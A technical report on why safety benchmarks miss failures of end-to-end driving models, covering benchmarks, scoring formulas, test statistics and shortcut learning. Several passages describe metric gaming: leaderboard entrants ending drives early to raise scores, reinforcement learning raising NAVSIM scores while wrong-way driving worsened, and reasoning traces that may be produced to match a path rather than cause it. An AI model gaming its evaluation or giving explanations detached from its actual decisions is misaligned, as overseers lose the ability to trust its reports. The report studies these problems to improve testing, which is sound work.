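# Hidden failures in end-to-end driving models: why safety tests miss them and how they are found

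## How learned driving models work and how they are tested

SimLingo is an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns front-camera images into a planned path for a car. It does well in the standard scenarios of the CARLA driving simulator, which include pedestrians crossing the road. But *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested it with a small group of pedestrians walking along the car's own lane, and the car collided in 87 percent of cases.

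A failure like this can go unnoticed for a long time because the usual tests contain nothing that would trigger it. How such a model learns to drive and which situations the tests include help explain why.

### Learning to drive by imitation

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving systems as a chain of separate modules. A perception module detects vehicles, people and lane markings, a prediction module estimates where the road users will move, a planning module chooses a path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that each module has a clear objective and that an engineer can usually tell which one went wrong, but it identifies the connections between modules as the weak point. A detector can improve on detection metrics without helping the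 planner, and the planner works from a delayed and simplified description of the scene that omits much of what the sensors recorded.

End-to-end driving is a response to that problem. The survey defines a system as end-to-end if training optimises the whole mapping, from sensor input to a path or control command, for the final driving task. The network may still contain recognisable parts. UniAD, an influential end-to-end model, detects and tracks objects, builds a map and forecasts motion, but it is trained so that all of these support planning.

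Joint training makes the resulting system harder to test. In a modular system, a tester can compare the detections with the true positions of objects, or swap in perfect detections and see whether the failure goes away. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of testing research, notes that end-to-end systems need not expose any such boundary between functions, which makes it harder to work out which function caused a fault. Often the tester can examine only how the system drives.

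Most end-to-end models learn by imitation. A recorded drive pairs the sensor data at each moment with the path the driver took over the next few seconds. The network receives the sensor data and outputs its own path. A loss function measures how far this path is from the driver's, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. In symbols, the aim is to find the weights *θ* that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(*o*), *τ*) over recorded pairs of an observation *o* and a path *τ*, where π_θ is the network and ℓ is the loss. Researchers call the basic form of this method behaviour cloning.

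Guan and colleagues trace end-to-end driving from ALVINN, an early network that mapped images of the road to steering commands, to PilotNet, which steered a real car after training on human demonstrations. Both were limited at junctions, where the same image is compatible with turning left, turning right or going straight on. Conditional imitation learning resolved this ambiguity by also giving the network a navigation command. Current models receive the command as a code, text or a series of points along the route.

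Models meant for real roads normally learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. NVIDIA, for example, has trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. In a simulator, a model can instead imitate a rule-based program. Such a program is called "privileged" because it reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator, while the model that learns from it has only cameras.

The loss in imitation learning compares the model's path with the driver's and carries no information about why the driver chose that path. A recording of a driver braking includes the whole scene but doesn't mark the object the driver braked for, so relying on any cue that regularly accompanies braking will help reduce the loss. The recordings also consist of situations that a competent driver got into, so a model that drifts out of them has few examples of how to get back.

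Researchers have added training stages after imitation. Some stages train the planner to reproduce the scores that a rule-based scorer assigns to candidate paths. Others use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These stages change the first of the two features more than the second. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *LaWanle* that most of this later training still starts from recorded situations, not from those the model reaches when it drives by itself.

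### From camera frames to text to path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a driving model built on a language model that can process images. It can take instructions in words, and before it outputs a path, it can produce text that describes the scene and its decision, called a reasoning trace. Developers hope that general knowledge from the language model's earlier training will help in situations that are rare in driving data. They also hope to benefit from the trace, since people can read it and a monitoring program could check it while the car drives. Guan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language improves closed-loop driving or only the explanations.

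Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA (2025) describes in detail, is a good example to follow through one decision. The car approaches an all-way stop, where a black SUV and a white pickup have already entered the junction.

The model takes images from two forward cameras, one with a 120-degree view and one with a 30-degree view for distant objects, along with the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route. A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens. The language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes in the whole sequence and generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. According to the trace for this junction, the car is stopping because of the stop sign and the oncoming traffic, must yield because of the two other vehicles, and then continues straight ahead.

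A second, smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. It uses the language model's stored internal state, which covers the images, the motion record and the trace. It starts with 64 pairs of random numbers, each pair representing an acceleration and a curvature, and refines them in ten steps. At each step it computes a direction of change *v* from the current values *a* and the stored state, then replaces *a* with *a* + 0.1 × *v*. This procedure is called flow matching. Simple equations of motion then convert the final values into positions. For every tenth of a second, the acceleration changes the car's speed, and the curvature multiplied by the speed changes its heading. The resulting path covers a little over six seconds, and a conventional controller follows it. NVIDIA reports that the whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, and it has driven a test car with the model on city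 streets.

The architecture does not guarantee that the text determines the path, although the order of these steps suggests it does. The action expert can use the images directly as well as the trace, so the model has to learn the connection between the text and the path in training.

NVIDIA trained that connection in stages. The model first learned to output paths, then to produce traces, using a purpose-built dataset of 700,000 video segments called Chain of Causation. Each label contains a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and its causes, which must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. This restriction exists because earlier datasets let annotators watch the whole clip, and their explanations sometimes cited events that happened after the decision. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels, and human annotators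 produced a smaller, more carefully checked share.

NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained on these examples could still produce a trace and a path that contradicted each other, so it added a reinforcement-learning stage with three rewards. For the first, a separate reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against the reference label. The second rewards paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. The third rewards consistency between the trace and the path. A program translates the path into elementary manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out from the trace what the car is supposed to do. It awards 1 if the two agree in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37 percent.

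The consistency reward can show that a trace about stopping goes with a path that stops, but not that the car stopped because of the stop sign. A model could choose the path from the images and produce a matching explanation alongside it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a model's plan against recorded driving without letting the model move the car. The tester gives the model the sensor data from one recorded moment, scores the path it plans, and goes on to the next moment, where the car is still where the human driver took it. NVIDIA, for instance, had a small version of Alpamayo-R1 generate six paths at each moment and measured how far the closest one was from the human path. Over six seconds, the average distance was 0.79 metres, against 0.83 metres for the same network trained without reasoning traces. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat. Guan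 and colleagues object that such distances often fail to show whether a car makes progress, avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes.

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change its next input. If its plan takes the car half a metre too far to the left, the next image is taken from that position, and the model has to plan from there. Closed-loop testing needs a simulator or a real road. The car the model drives is called the ego vehicle.

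Five benchmarks supply most of the results discussed in this report. Only NAVSIM is open-loop, and according to Gao and colleagues in *LaWanle*, researchers now develop and compare end-to-end models mostly on it. Its scenes come from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and *RAP* (2025) notes that its makers removed trivial straight driving and kept scenes in which the driver's intention changes. From one recorded frame, the model plans the next four seconds, and NAVSIM calculates what would happen if the car followed that plan, such as whether it would hit something or leave the road. In the second version, the model also plans from artificial camera views of the scene four seconds later. *RAP* presents this addition as a simulation of closed-loop testing, which seems generous because the makers rendered the views in advance, near the human driver's position, so the model never receives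 an image that results from its own plan.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, whose images come from a game engine. It has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types, and every route contains one safety-critical event. The routes are about 150 metres long, according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025). The two main results are the success rate, which is the share of routes the car finishes in time without a counted violation, and the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

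The other three benchmarks let a model drive inside scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Software reconstructs the street in three dimensions from the recorded camera images, often as many small translucent blobs of colour. It can then render the street from positions where the recording car never was.

- HUGSIM has 436 scenarios from four driving datasets, lasting up to 100 seconds. Most of them add scripted vehicles to the scene, and some of these vehicles steer deliberately at the ego vehicle.
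- AlpaSim, from NVIDIA, uses clips of 20 seconds with a wide range of roads, weather and light. The other road users repeat what they did in the recording.
- Odyssey has 100 city routes of up to 100 seconds each, also with replayed traffic. A collision there does not end the drive.

Results from these simulators only partly show how a car would behave on the road. The rebuilt scenes look far more real than CARLA's, but they are reliable only near the original drive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such reconstructions as faithful "within captured corridors", and in its AlpaSim tests of Alpamayo-R1 NVIDIA discarded every event more than four metres from the recorded path. Replayed traffic also distorts results, because a car that brakes more cautiously than the human did may be hit from behind by a vehicle that cannot react to it. For CARLA, Gerstenecker and colleagues explicitly limit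 their claims to simulation, and regard robustness there as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

### Where the leading scores stand

The table lists the highest scores of learned, sensor-based models on five benchmarks. The *Bench2Drive* scores come from a June 2026 copy of its public leaderboard. The scores for the other four benchmarks come from *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven models.

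| Benchmark | Type of test | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | open-loop | DrivoR | 93.7 of 100 |
| NAVSIM, second version | open-loop | WA-JEPA | 91.7 of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | closed-loop, CARLA | AlignDrive | 89.07 of 100 |
| AlpaSim | closed-loop, rebuilt scenes | Lao Siji | 0.907 of 1 |
| HUGSIM | closed-loop, rebuilt scenes | WA-JEPA | 0.461 of 1 |
| Odyssey | closed-loop, rebuilt scenes | py123d_garage | 55.2 (route driving score) |

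The top models on NAVSIM score nearly as high as the recorded human driver, who scores 94.6 on the first version and 94.5 on the second. SimLingo, the model with the pedestrian problem, is near the top of Bench2Drive with a driving score of about 85.

Lao Siji's AlpaSim score of 0.907 needs some caution, because it is the authors' own model and they used the same 433 scenes to help choose its design. The comparison also leaves out stronger entries from NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, where Lao Siji came third. Lao Siji and py123d_garage, which scores 0.774, are the only models in the comparison that had trained inside AlpaSim, on other scenes. None of the other five scores above 0.38. The authors concede that for models new to the simulator, the score reflects unfamiliarity with it as much as planning ability.

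Still, the advantage models have on the benchmark they trained on does not fully explain why open-loop and closed-loop rankings differ. DrivoR ranks first of seven models on the first version of NAVSIM, but fourth on AlpaSim, fourth on Odyssey and fifth on HUGSIM, where none of them had trained. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues report the difference as an observation and choose not to calculate a rank correlation from so few models, which seems right.

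The comparison also includes Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on real roads. It keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, with a human driver responsible throughout. In AlpaSim it scores zero in 247 of the 433 scenes. It has no route input and cannot turn at junctions, so this result is not evidence that it is unsafe in its intended use. A benchmark score measures how well a model does the benchmark's task, which can be wider or narrower than the model's task on the road.

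### What makes a failure a behaviour discrepancy

The subject here is the behaviour discrepancy, an unsafe difference between what a driving model does in standard tests and what it does in a specific condition, or between the reasoning it outputs and the path it drives. The term excludes unsurprising failures, such as bad driving by a model with a low score. Finding a discrepancy requires a comparison, and three kinds are in use.

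One useful comparison tests the same model in two matched conditions. If a car crashes on a route with pedestrians in its lane, the cause could be the pedestrians, or it could be a narrow road or awkward traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues pair each altered route with a standard one on the same stretch of road, with the same traffic configuration, and change only the feature of interest. A model that passes the standard route and fails the altered one has a problem with that feature. The method depends on how well the two routes match, and it is much harder to hold everything else fixed in a rebuilt scene or on a real road.

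A VLA also allows a comparison between the path and the reasoning trace. If Alpamayo's trace at the all-way stop had included a plan to yield while its path continued at constant speed, a single run would have been enough to show that something was wrong. The comparison requires a way to translate between words and geometry, such as the list of elementary manoeuvres in NVIDIA's consistency reward. It is less useful when the trace is vague, because a trace that mentions caution is compatible with almost any path. Agreement between trace and path doesn't establish safety either, because a model can misread a scene, describe its misreading and act on it.

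The remaining comparison sets the model beside another competent driver in the same situation, mainly to show that a safe solution existed. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based expert to drive their altered routes, and it succeeded on 95.3 percent of them, so impossible routes can hardly explain the models' failures. A human recording can serve the same purpose. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues extracted ordinary right-angle turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. The recorded human drive passes 88 to 100 percent of these turns, depending on the benchmark, while no model reaches 80 percent on any benchmark.

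Neither reference driver is an entirely fair comparison for the model. The rule-based expert knows the exact position of every object. The human recording is a replay, so it cannot respond to vehicles added afterwards, and all its failed turns on HUGSIM are collisions with such vehicles. A gap between model and reference therefore shows that better driving was possible, but not necessarily with the model's own sensors.

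A discrepancy stays hidden only for one of two reasons. The first is that the condition that triggers it is rare in the test or missing from it. Benchmarks in CARLA commonly use the same types of scenario for training and testing, so a condition missing from training is also missing from the test. Focusing tests on the most dangerous cases does not solve this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports simulation tests of eight autopilots, in which the end-to-end systems had many more safety failures than the modular ones in situations that were not among the most critical. A tester who assumes a system that handles hard cases will also handle easier ones would not think to test those situations.

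The second requirement is that the test measure what goes wrong when the condition occurs. HUGSIM has many turns, and models fail many of them, but failed turns accounted for only 8 to 12 percent of the lost score for three models that Gao and colleagues examined in *LaWanle*. Most of the rest was lost in encounters with the scripted traffic. *Driving on Memory* (2026) gives a more extreme example, comparing DrivoR with a version that has no camera input. On the part of HUGSIM built from the nuScenes dataset, the model with cameras scores 36.4 percent and the version without them scores 32.2 percent. The paper suggests that the gap is small because the 87 scenarios in this part derive from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

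## What a benchmark score leaves out

Leaderboards rank driving models by their average score. The benchmark scores each route or scene by combining several measurements of how the car drove, then averages these scores over hundreds or thousands of cases. A dangerous failure can have almost no effect on the result of either step. If the condition that triggers the failure is rare, the failure may never occur during the test.

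### How the driving score treats a collision

The driving score comes from the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, and *Bench2Drive* follows the formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. For each route, the evaluator takes the percentage of the distance completed, *R*, and multiplies it by a factor *p* for every violation:

route score = *R* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

A car that finishes a route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49. The driving score is the mean of all route scores.

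CARLA's own leaderboard switched to another formula in March 2025. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each kind of violation has a coefficient *c*, and the evaluator adds up the coefficients of all violations before it applies a single penalty:

route score = *R* / (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

| Violation | Version 2.0: factor for each violation | Version 2.1: coefficient | Version 2.1: factor after one violation |
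|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single violation lowers the score by about the same amount in versions 2.0 and 2.1, but repeated violations lower it less in 2.1. CARLA made the change because entrants had learned to raise their scores by ending a drive early. For example, a car that hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route scores 7.2 under version 2.0 if it stops for good after two kilometres, and 0.6 if it drives the whole route. Under version 2.1, the same two drives score 8.3 and 12.5, so the car gets a higher score by finishing the route.

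Bench2Drive's short routes leave little room for violations to accumulate, so its driving score hides failures mainly through averaging. In a hypothetical example, two models drive its 220 routes. Model A finishes every route, and its only violations are hitting a pedestrian on each of the five routes of one scenario type. Those five routes score 50 each, so its driving score is (215 × 100 + 5 × 50) / 220 = 98.9. Model B never hits anything, but on ten routes it stops for good at the halfway point, behind an obstacle it could have passed. Its driving score is (210 × 100 + 10 × 50) / 220 = 97.7. Model A also has the higher success rate, at 97.7 percent against 95.5 percent.

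Model A fails every time in one situation, and this lowers its score by 1.1 points out of 100. CARLA's newer formula would not change either model's score, because a first collision with a pedestrian still halves the route score. Bench2Drive also reports results for five broad skills, but these would do little to reveal this failure. Model A would pass 92 percent of the 60 routes in the emergency-braking group, which covers 12 scenario types.

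In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found that a model that made contact with parked cars scored higher than drivers that stopped for them. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in steps until the gap closed. At the four narrowest widths, the correct decision was to stop. SimLingo made contact with the parked cars in all 12 runs at these widths, with an average score of 52.2. A rule-based expert stopped in all 12 and averaged 37.8, and two learned models that also stopped every time averaged 39.1 and 40.6. Across all widths, the expert came last of seven drivers.

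Pushing through doesn't always earn a high score, since another model, BridgeDrive, made contact in all 12 runs and averaged only 36.1. The line between passable and blocked is also partly a convention. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, but Bulat and colleagues count gaps of up to 2.07 metres as blocked because they require room for mirrors and a safety margin. One model got through the 2.07-metre gap without contact. Bulat and colleagues' alternative measure, decision accuracy, averages the share of clean passes where the road is passable and the share of stops where it is blocked, so a car that always stops scores 0.5. The expert averaged 0.74 and the best learned model 0.60 across the driving tests that included a reason to stop.

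A model's driving score can depend on steering that the model did not do. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive often discards the steering angle implied by the model's path and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames. When they switched this behaviour off and reran two well-known older models on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that ignored the cameras, drove at a constant 18 km/h and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss. The controller also pulls a drifting car back to the route, which hides the errors that closed-loop tests are meant to expose.

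### What the PDM score counts

The standard measure on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, a simple simulation moves the car along its four-second plan while other road users repeat their recorded motion, and the scorer calculates:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

All five terms lie between 0 and 1. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress along the route relative to an estimate of the most it could safely make. TTC is 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to a collision, and C depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) stay within comfortable limits.

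The scorer applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to the averaged columns in a published table, since a product of averages generally differs from an average of products. If a model avoids collisions in 98 percent of scenes and stays on the road in 96 percent, a reader cannot work out from those two figures how many scenes went wrong.

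In a single scene, the PDM score is stricter than the driving score, because a collision with a pedestrian reduces it to zero. But the standard test set has 12,146 scenes, so one more such collision lowers the mean score by less than 0.01 points out of 100. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) therefore count the scenes that score zero separately and call them catastrophic failures. DiffusionDrive, the model they started from, had a mean score of 88.1 and scored zero in 653 scenes. Their modified version scored zero in 340 scenes, 48 percent fewer, while the mean rose only to 90.3. A model could gain the same 2.2 points without reducing collisions, by making about six percentage points more progress in the scenes it already passes.

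DriveSafer mainly reduced the number of plans that left the drivable area, from 448 to 154. The remaining catastrophic failures fell only from 205 to 186, so the method did little about collisions. It penalises unsafe plans during training, and while driving it compares several slightly altered plans and chooses the one that looks safest according to a map and the predicted motion of other road users. This assumes that the car knows its position on the map to within a lane, and how often such plans would fail on a real road is still unknown.

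Some unsafe driving does not affect the PDM score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that the NAVSIM scorer measures whether a car drives in the right direction for its lane but gives the result a weight of zero. They built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly equal in everything the formula counts, but one plan in each pair took the car into an oncoming lane. These cars drove an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way. The mean difference in score between paired plans was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

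An omission like this matters more once developers train models on the score. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive improved its PDM score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another model, NoRD, improved on both. In the extended score used by the second version of NAVSIM, driving the wrong way or through a red light can also reduce a scene's score to zero, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). The extended score waives the penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, which avoids some false alarms but also excuses a model for copying a human's mistake.

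### What a test without failures can establish

Even a perfect score function can only count failures that happen. Suppose that a car fails with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could be, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent. For 220 clean runs, the bound is 3/220, or about 1.4 percent, which allows one failure in 73 runs.

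The bound is much weaker for a single type of situation. Bench2Drive has five routes per scenario type, which is too few for the approximation to be accurate, and the exact equation gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 percent. A model could pass all five routes with a crossing pedestrian and still fail in almost half of such encounters.

If a hidden failure has a trigger that occurs in 1 run in 1,000, and the car fails 80 percent of the time when it occurs, the overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 per run. The chance of at least one failure in 220 random runs is 1 − 0.9992²²⁰, or 16 percent. In 80 percent of such 220-run tests, the trigger would never occur. A tester would need about 3,740 random runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single failure, and one failure in thousands of runs would look like bad luck. A tester who already suspects the trigger and creates it deliberately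 needs only two runs for a 96 percent chance. Testers therefore use targeted search, including importance sampling, which tests rare conditions more often and corrects for this when estimating the overall failure rate.

Neither 220 nor 3,740 runs would support a claim about traffic unless they were a random sample of it. Every Bench2Drive route contains a critical event, and the 44 event types have equal weight. The training data has a nearly even mix of weather and comes mostly from two large artificial towns. On real roads, most 150-metre stretches contain no emergency, rain is more common in some places than others, and many things happen that are not among the 44 types. The failure rate on Bench2Drive can be far higher than in ordinary traffic because the test contains so many emergencies, but it can also be zero for a condition that causes crashes every week.

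NAVSIM also filters its real recordings instead of sampling them at random. It excludes scenes in which keeping the same speed and heading scored above 0.8, and scenes in which the recorded human scored below 0.8. This makes the test harder and removes faulty annotations, but it presumably also removes some scenes in which the human drove badly because the situation was difficult.

Repeated runs on the same routes show how much the outcome varies on those routes, but not how the model would perform on others. Since everyone tests on the same published routes, developers can keep the design that happens to do best on them.

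Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to real roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. By comparison, the 220 Bench2Drive routes total about 33 kilometres.

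Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Measuring the rate of more frequent events, such as injuries, takes fewer miles, but a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths. In a follow-up, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting until automated cars were nearly perfect would itself lead to avoidable deaths. The mileage calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but a retrained end-to-end model is statistically a new driver, so its mileage count starts again at zero.

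### Variation from one run to the next

The same model can also get different results on the same route. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that results in CARLA varied substantially between tests with identical starting conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes this kind of variation in simulators partly to physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. Bulat and colleagues report that fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, still does not reproduce a CARLA run.

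The simulator may not be the only cause of variation between runs. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), two expert programs each drove the same emergency-braking route three times. The rule-based program drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while the program trained by reinforcement learning drove at substantially different speeds. One route is little evidence, but the result suggests that a learned driver can add variation too.

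Researchers sometimes treat a test as defective if its outcome changes between runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found inconsistent outcomes in 1 to 5 percent of its simulated tests and removed those tests from its dataset. That makes sense for training a program to select tests, but it would be a mistake in a safety assessment. A car that crashes on one run in twenty has a dangerous fault, and a tester would find it in the inconsistent tests.

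Training adds more variation, because the network's initial weights and the order of the examples usually depend on random numbers. *MOVER* (2026) reports results for copies of a comparison model, ResWorld, that differed only in their random seeds. One copy had a driving score of 89.52 on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and another had 87.41, and their success rates differed by five routes. On the June 2026 copy of the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, the models in second to fifth place score between 86.87 and 85.94, each listed as a single average without error bars. If their scores vary as much as ResWorld's, their order is weak evidence of which model is better. The 2.1-point gap between the ResWorld copies is also nearly twice the 1.1 points that Model A lost for hitting every pedestrian in one scenario type.

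NAVSIM scores are far more stable. *CLOVER* (2026) notes that the official test always gives a trained model the same score, and its three training runs with different seeds ended within 0.02 points of each other. A small difference on NAVSIM may therefore be repeatable. But that doesn't make the score a better measure of safety, because a plan that drives into the wrong lane gets the same lenient score every time.

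### Safe2Drive: harder scenarios and a stricter score

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both the choice of scenarios and the score. They added 100 scenarios to Bench2Drive's evaluation software. In 75, the car drives through a work zone with barrels or similar objects, where it may have to change lane, merge, follow a detour or leave the road within the zone. In 10, pedestrians cross where drivers don't expect them. In the other 15, a vulnerable road user stays hidden until late, for example a child behind a bus or someone behind a building at a blind corner. These are ordinary hazards, and the scenarios take place in CARLA towns that the models were trained in.

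The tests used two publicly available models without retraining them. LEAD uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that uses only cameras. LEAD's reported driving score on the standard routes is 94.70, higher than the top score on the public leaderboard, where LEAD has no entry.

The new SafeDriving Score keeps the standard penalties and multiplies the route score by further factors:

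- 0.5 for hitting a work-zone object, instead of the 0.65 for other static objects
- 0.8 for each collision without any braking in the 20 frames before it
- 0.95 for each section of the route on which the car strays moderately from its lane position, and 0.9 if it strays further

A car that finishes a route but hits a traffic cone without braking scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40, before any deduction for lane position. Sahu and colleagues average these scores over all routes and multiply the result by a comfort score. They divide each drive into 20-frame segments, and the comfort score is the share of segments in which six measures of acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits.

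The published figures make it possible to separate the harder scenarios from the stricter score.

| Measurement | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard routes, standard driving score | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Safe2Drive routes, standard driving score | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Safe2Drive routes, with the added safety penalties | 36.88 | 37.58 |
| Safe2Drive routes, multiplied by comfort (SafeDriving Score) | 11.85 | 15.27 |

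For LEAD, the new scenarios account for about 55 of the 83 points lost, the added safety penalties for 3 and the comfort factor for 25. SimLingo's losses split in nearly the same proportions. Most of the points lost are therefore due to the scenarios and would have been lost under the old score too. Success rates confirm this, falling from 82 to 37 percent for LEAD and from 67 to 48 percent for SimLingo.

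Comparing 94.70 directly with 11.85 would exaggerate the effect. Sahu and colleagues do not give a SafeDriving Score for the standard routes, where the comfort factor might also be low. If LEAD drove no more smoothly there than on the new routes, multiplying 94.70 by its comfort score of 0.321 would alone reduce it to about 30.

The comfort factor itself may be unreliable. Its six measures and 20-frame segments closely match those of the comfort measure in Bench2Drive, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this measure mainly tracks how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97, partly because a stationary car passes every limit. It is unclear whether Safe2Drive's code has the same faults. But the two models are less than one point apart before the comfort factor is applied, so SimLingo's 3.4-point lead in the SafeDriving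 Score depends almost entirely on that factor.

The standard driving score is more useful when broken down by scenario type:

| Scenario type | Routes | LEAD: driving score | SimLingo: driving score | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 33.29 | 36% | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 55.76 | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 69.71 | 60% | 40% |

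The two models have similar combined scores (39.95 and 41.00), but SimLingo is much better than LEAD with hidden road users and worse in work zones. Work zones dominate the average because there are so many of them. The causes of failure also differ. LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19. A car that fails to enter a confusing work zone is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, but a safety assessment should count it separately from one that drives into the barrels.

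LEAD ran red lights on three routes, all in clear daylight. SimLingo did so on six, four in clear daylight and two on stormy nights. Poor visibility cannot explain the daytime violations, and Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble deciding when a visible signal requires them to stop. This doesn't show that clear weather makes violations more likely, because each route appears in only one kind of weather. The 34 daytime routes may include more traffic lights or harder junctions.

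Whether a car can avoid a collision depends heavily on its approach speed. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night, and both SimLingo and LEAD hit the child. SimLingo does so at 36 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child becomes visible. LEAD does so at 21 km/h after 1.2 seconds, having alternately braked and accelerated. Immediate braking at 6 metres per second squared, a plausible value for a wet road, would have reduced SimLingo's speed by about 14 km/h and LEAD's by about 26 km/h. LEAD could therefore probably have avoided the collision, or nearly avoided it. SimLingo could not have stopped in time, and its mistake was approaching too fast for the conditions.

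Sahu and colleagues report no runs by a human or a rule-based expert, so it is unclear how many of the 100 scenarios a competent driver could complete without a violation. *Fail2Drive* is stronger on this point because its expert succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes. Sahu and colleagues' results also come entirely from simulation. They are good evidence that a high Bench2Drive score does not carry over to common hazards in the same simulator, but they give no estimate of how often either model would fail on a real road.

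## Models that rely on memorised cues

LEAD and SimLingo complete most of CARLA's standard routes but fail at many work zones in towns they trained in. A likely reason is that such models base their manoeuvres on what researchers call shortcuts, which are details that predict the right action in the training data but are not the reason for it.

### Why imitation rewards the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example in which a network learns to imitate a driver from video of both the road and the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, an indicator light on the dashboard comes on. The network can predict braking from the pedestrian or from the light, and the light is easier to learn because it always looks the same and stays in the same place. Once the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only if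 the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light to decide when to brake can approach a pedestrian without ever braking.

A driving network can learn to use the cause of a driver's action or a cue that accompanies the action. If the cue and the action almost always occur together in the recordings, a network that uses only the cue has almost the same average loss as one that uses only the cause. Testing them on recordings held back from training doesn't separate them either, because the cue accompanies the action there too. A tester can tell them apart only by changing the cue while keeping the cause the same. Only the network that uses the cue then changes its output.

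A closed-loop test can also miss a model's reliance on memorised cues if it reuses training scenarios. CARLA's standard construction site always has a warning sign and a row of cones. A car that steers around the site passes the test whether it detected that something blocks the lane or changes lanes whenever cones appear.

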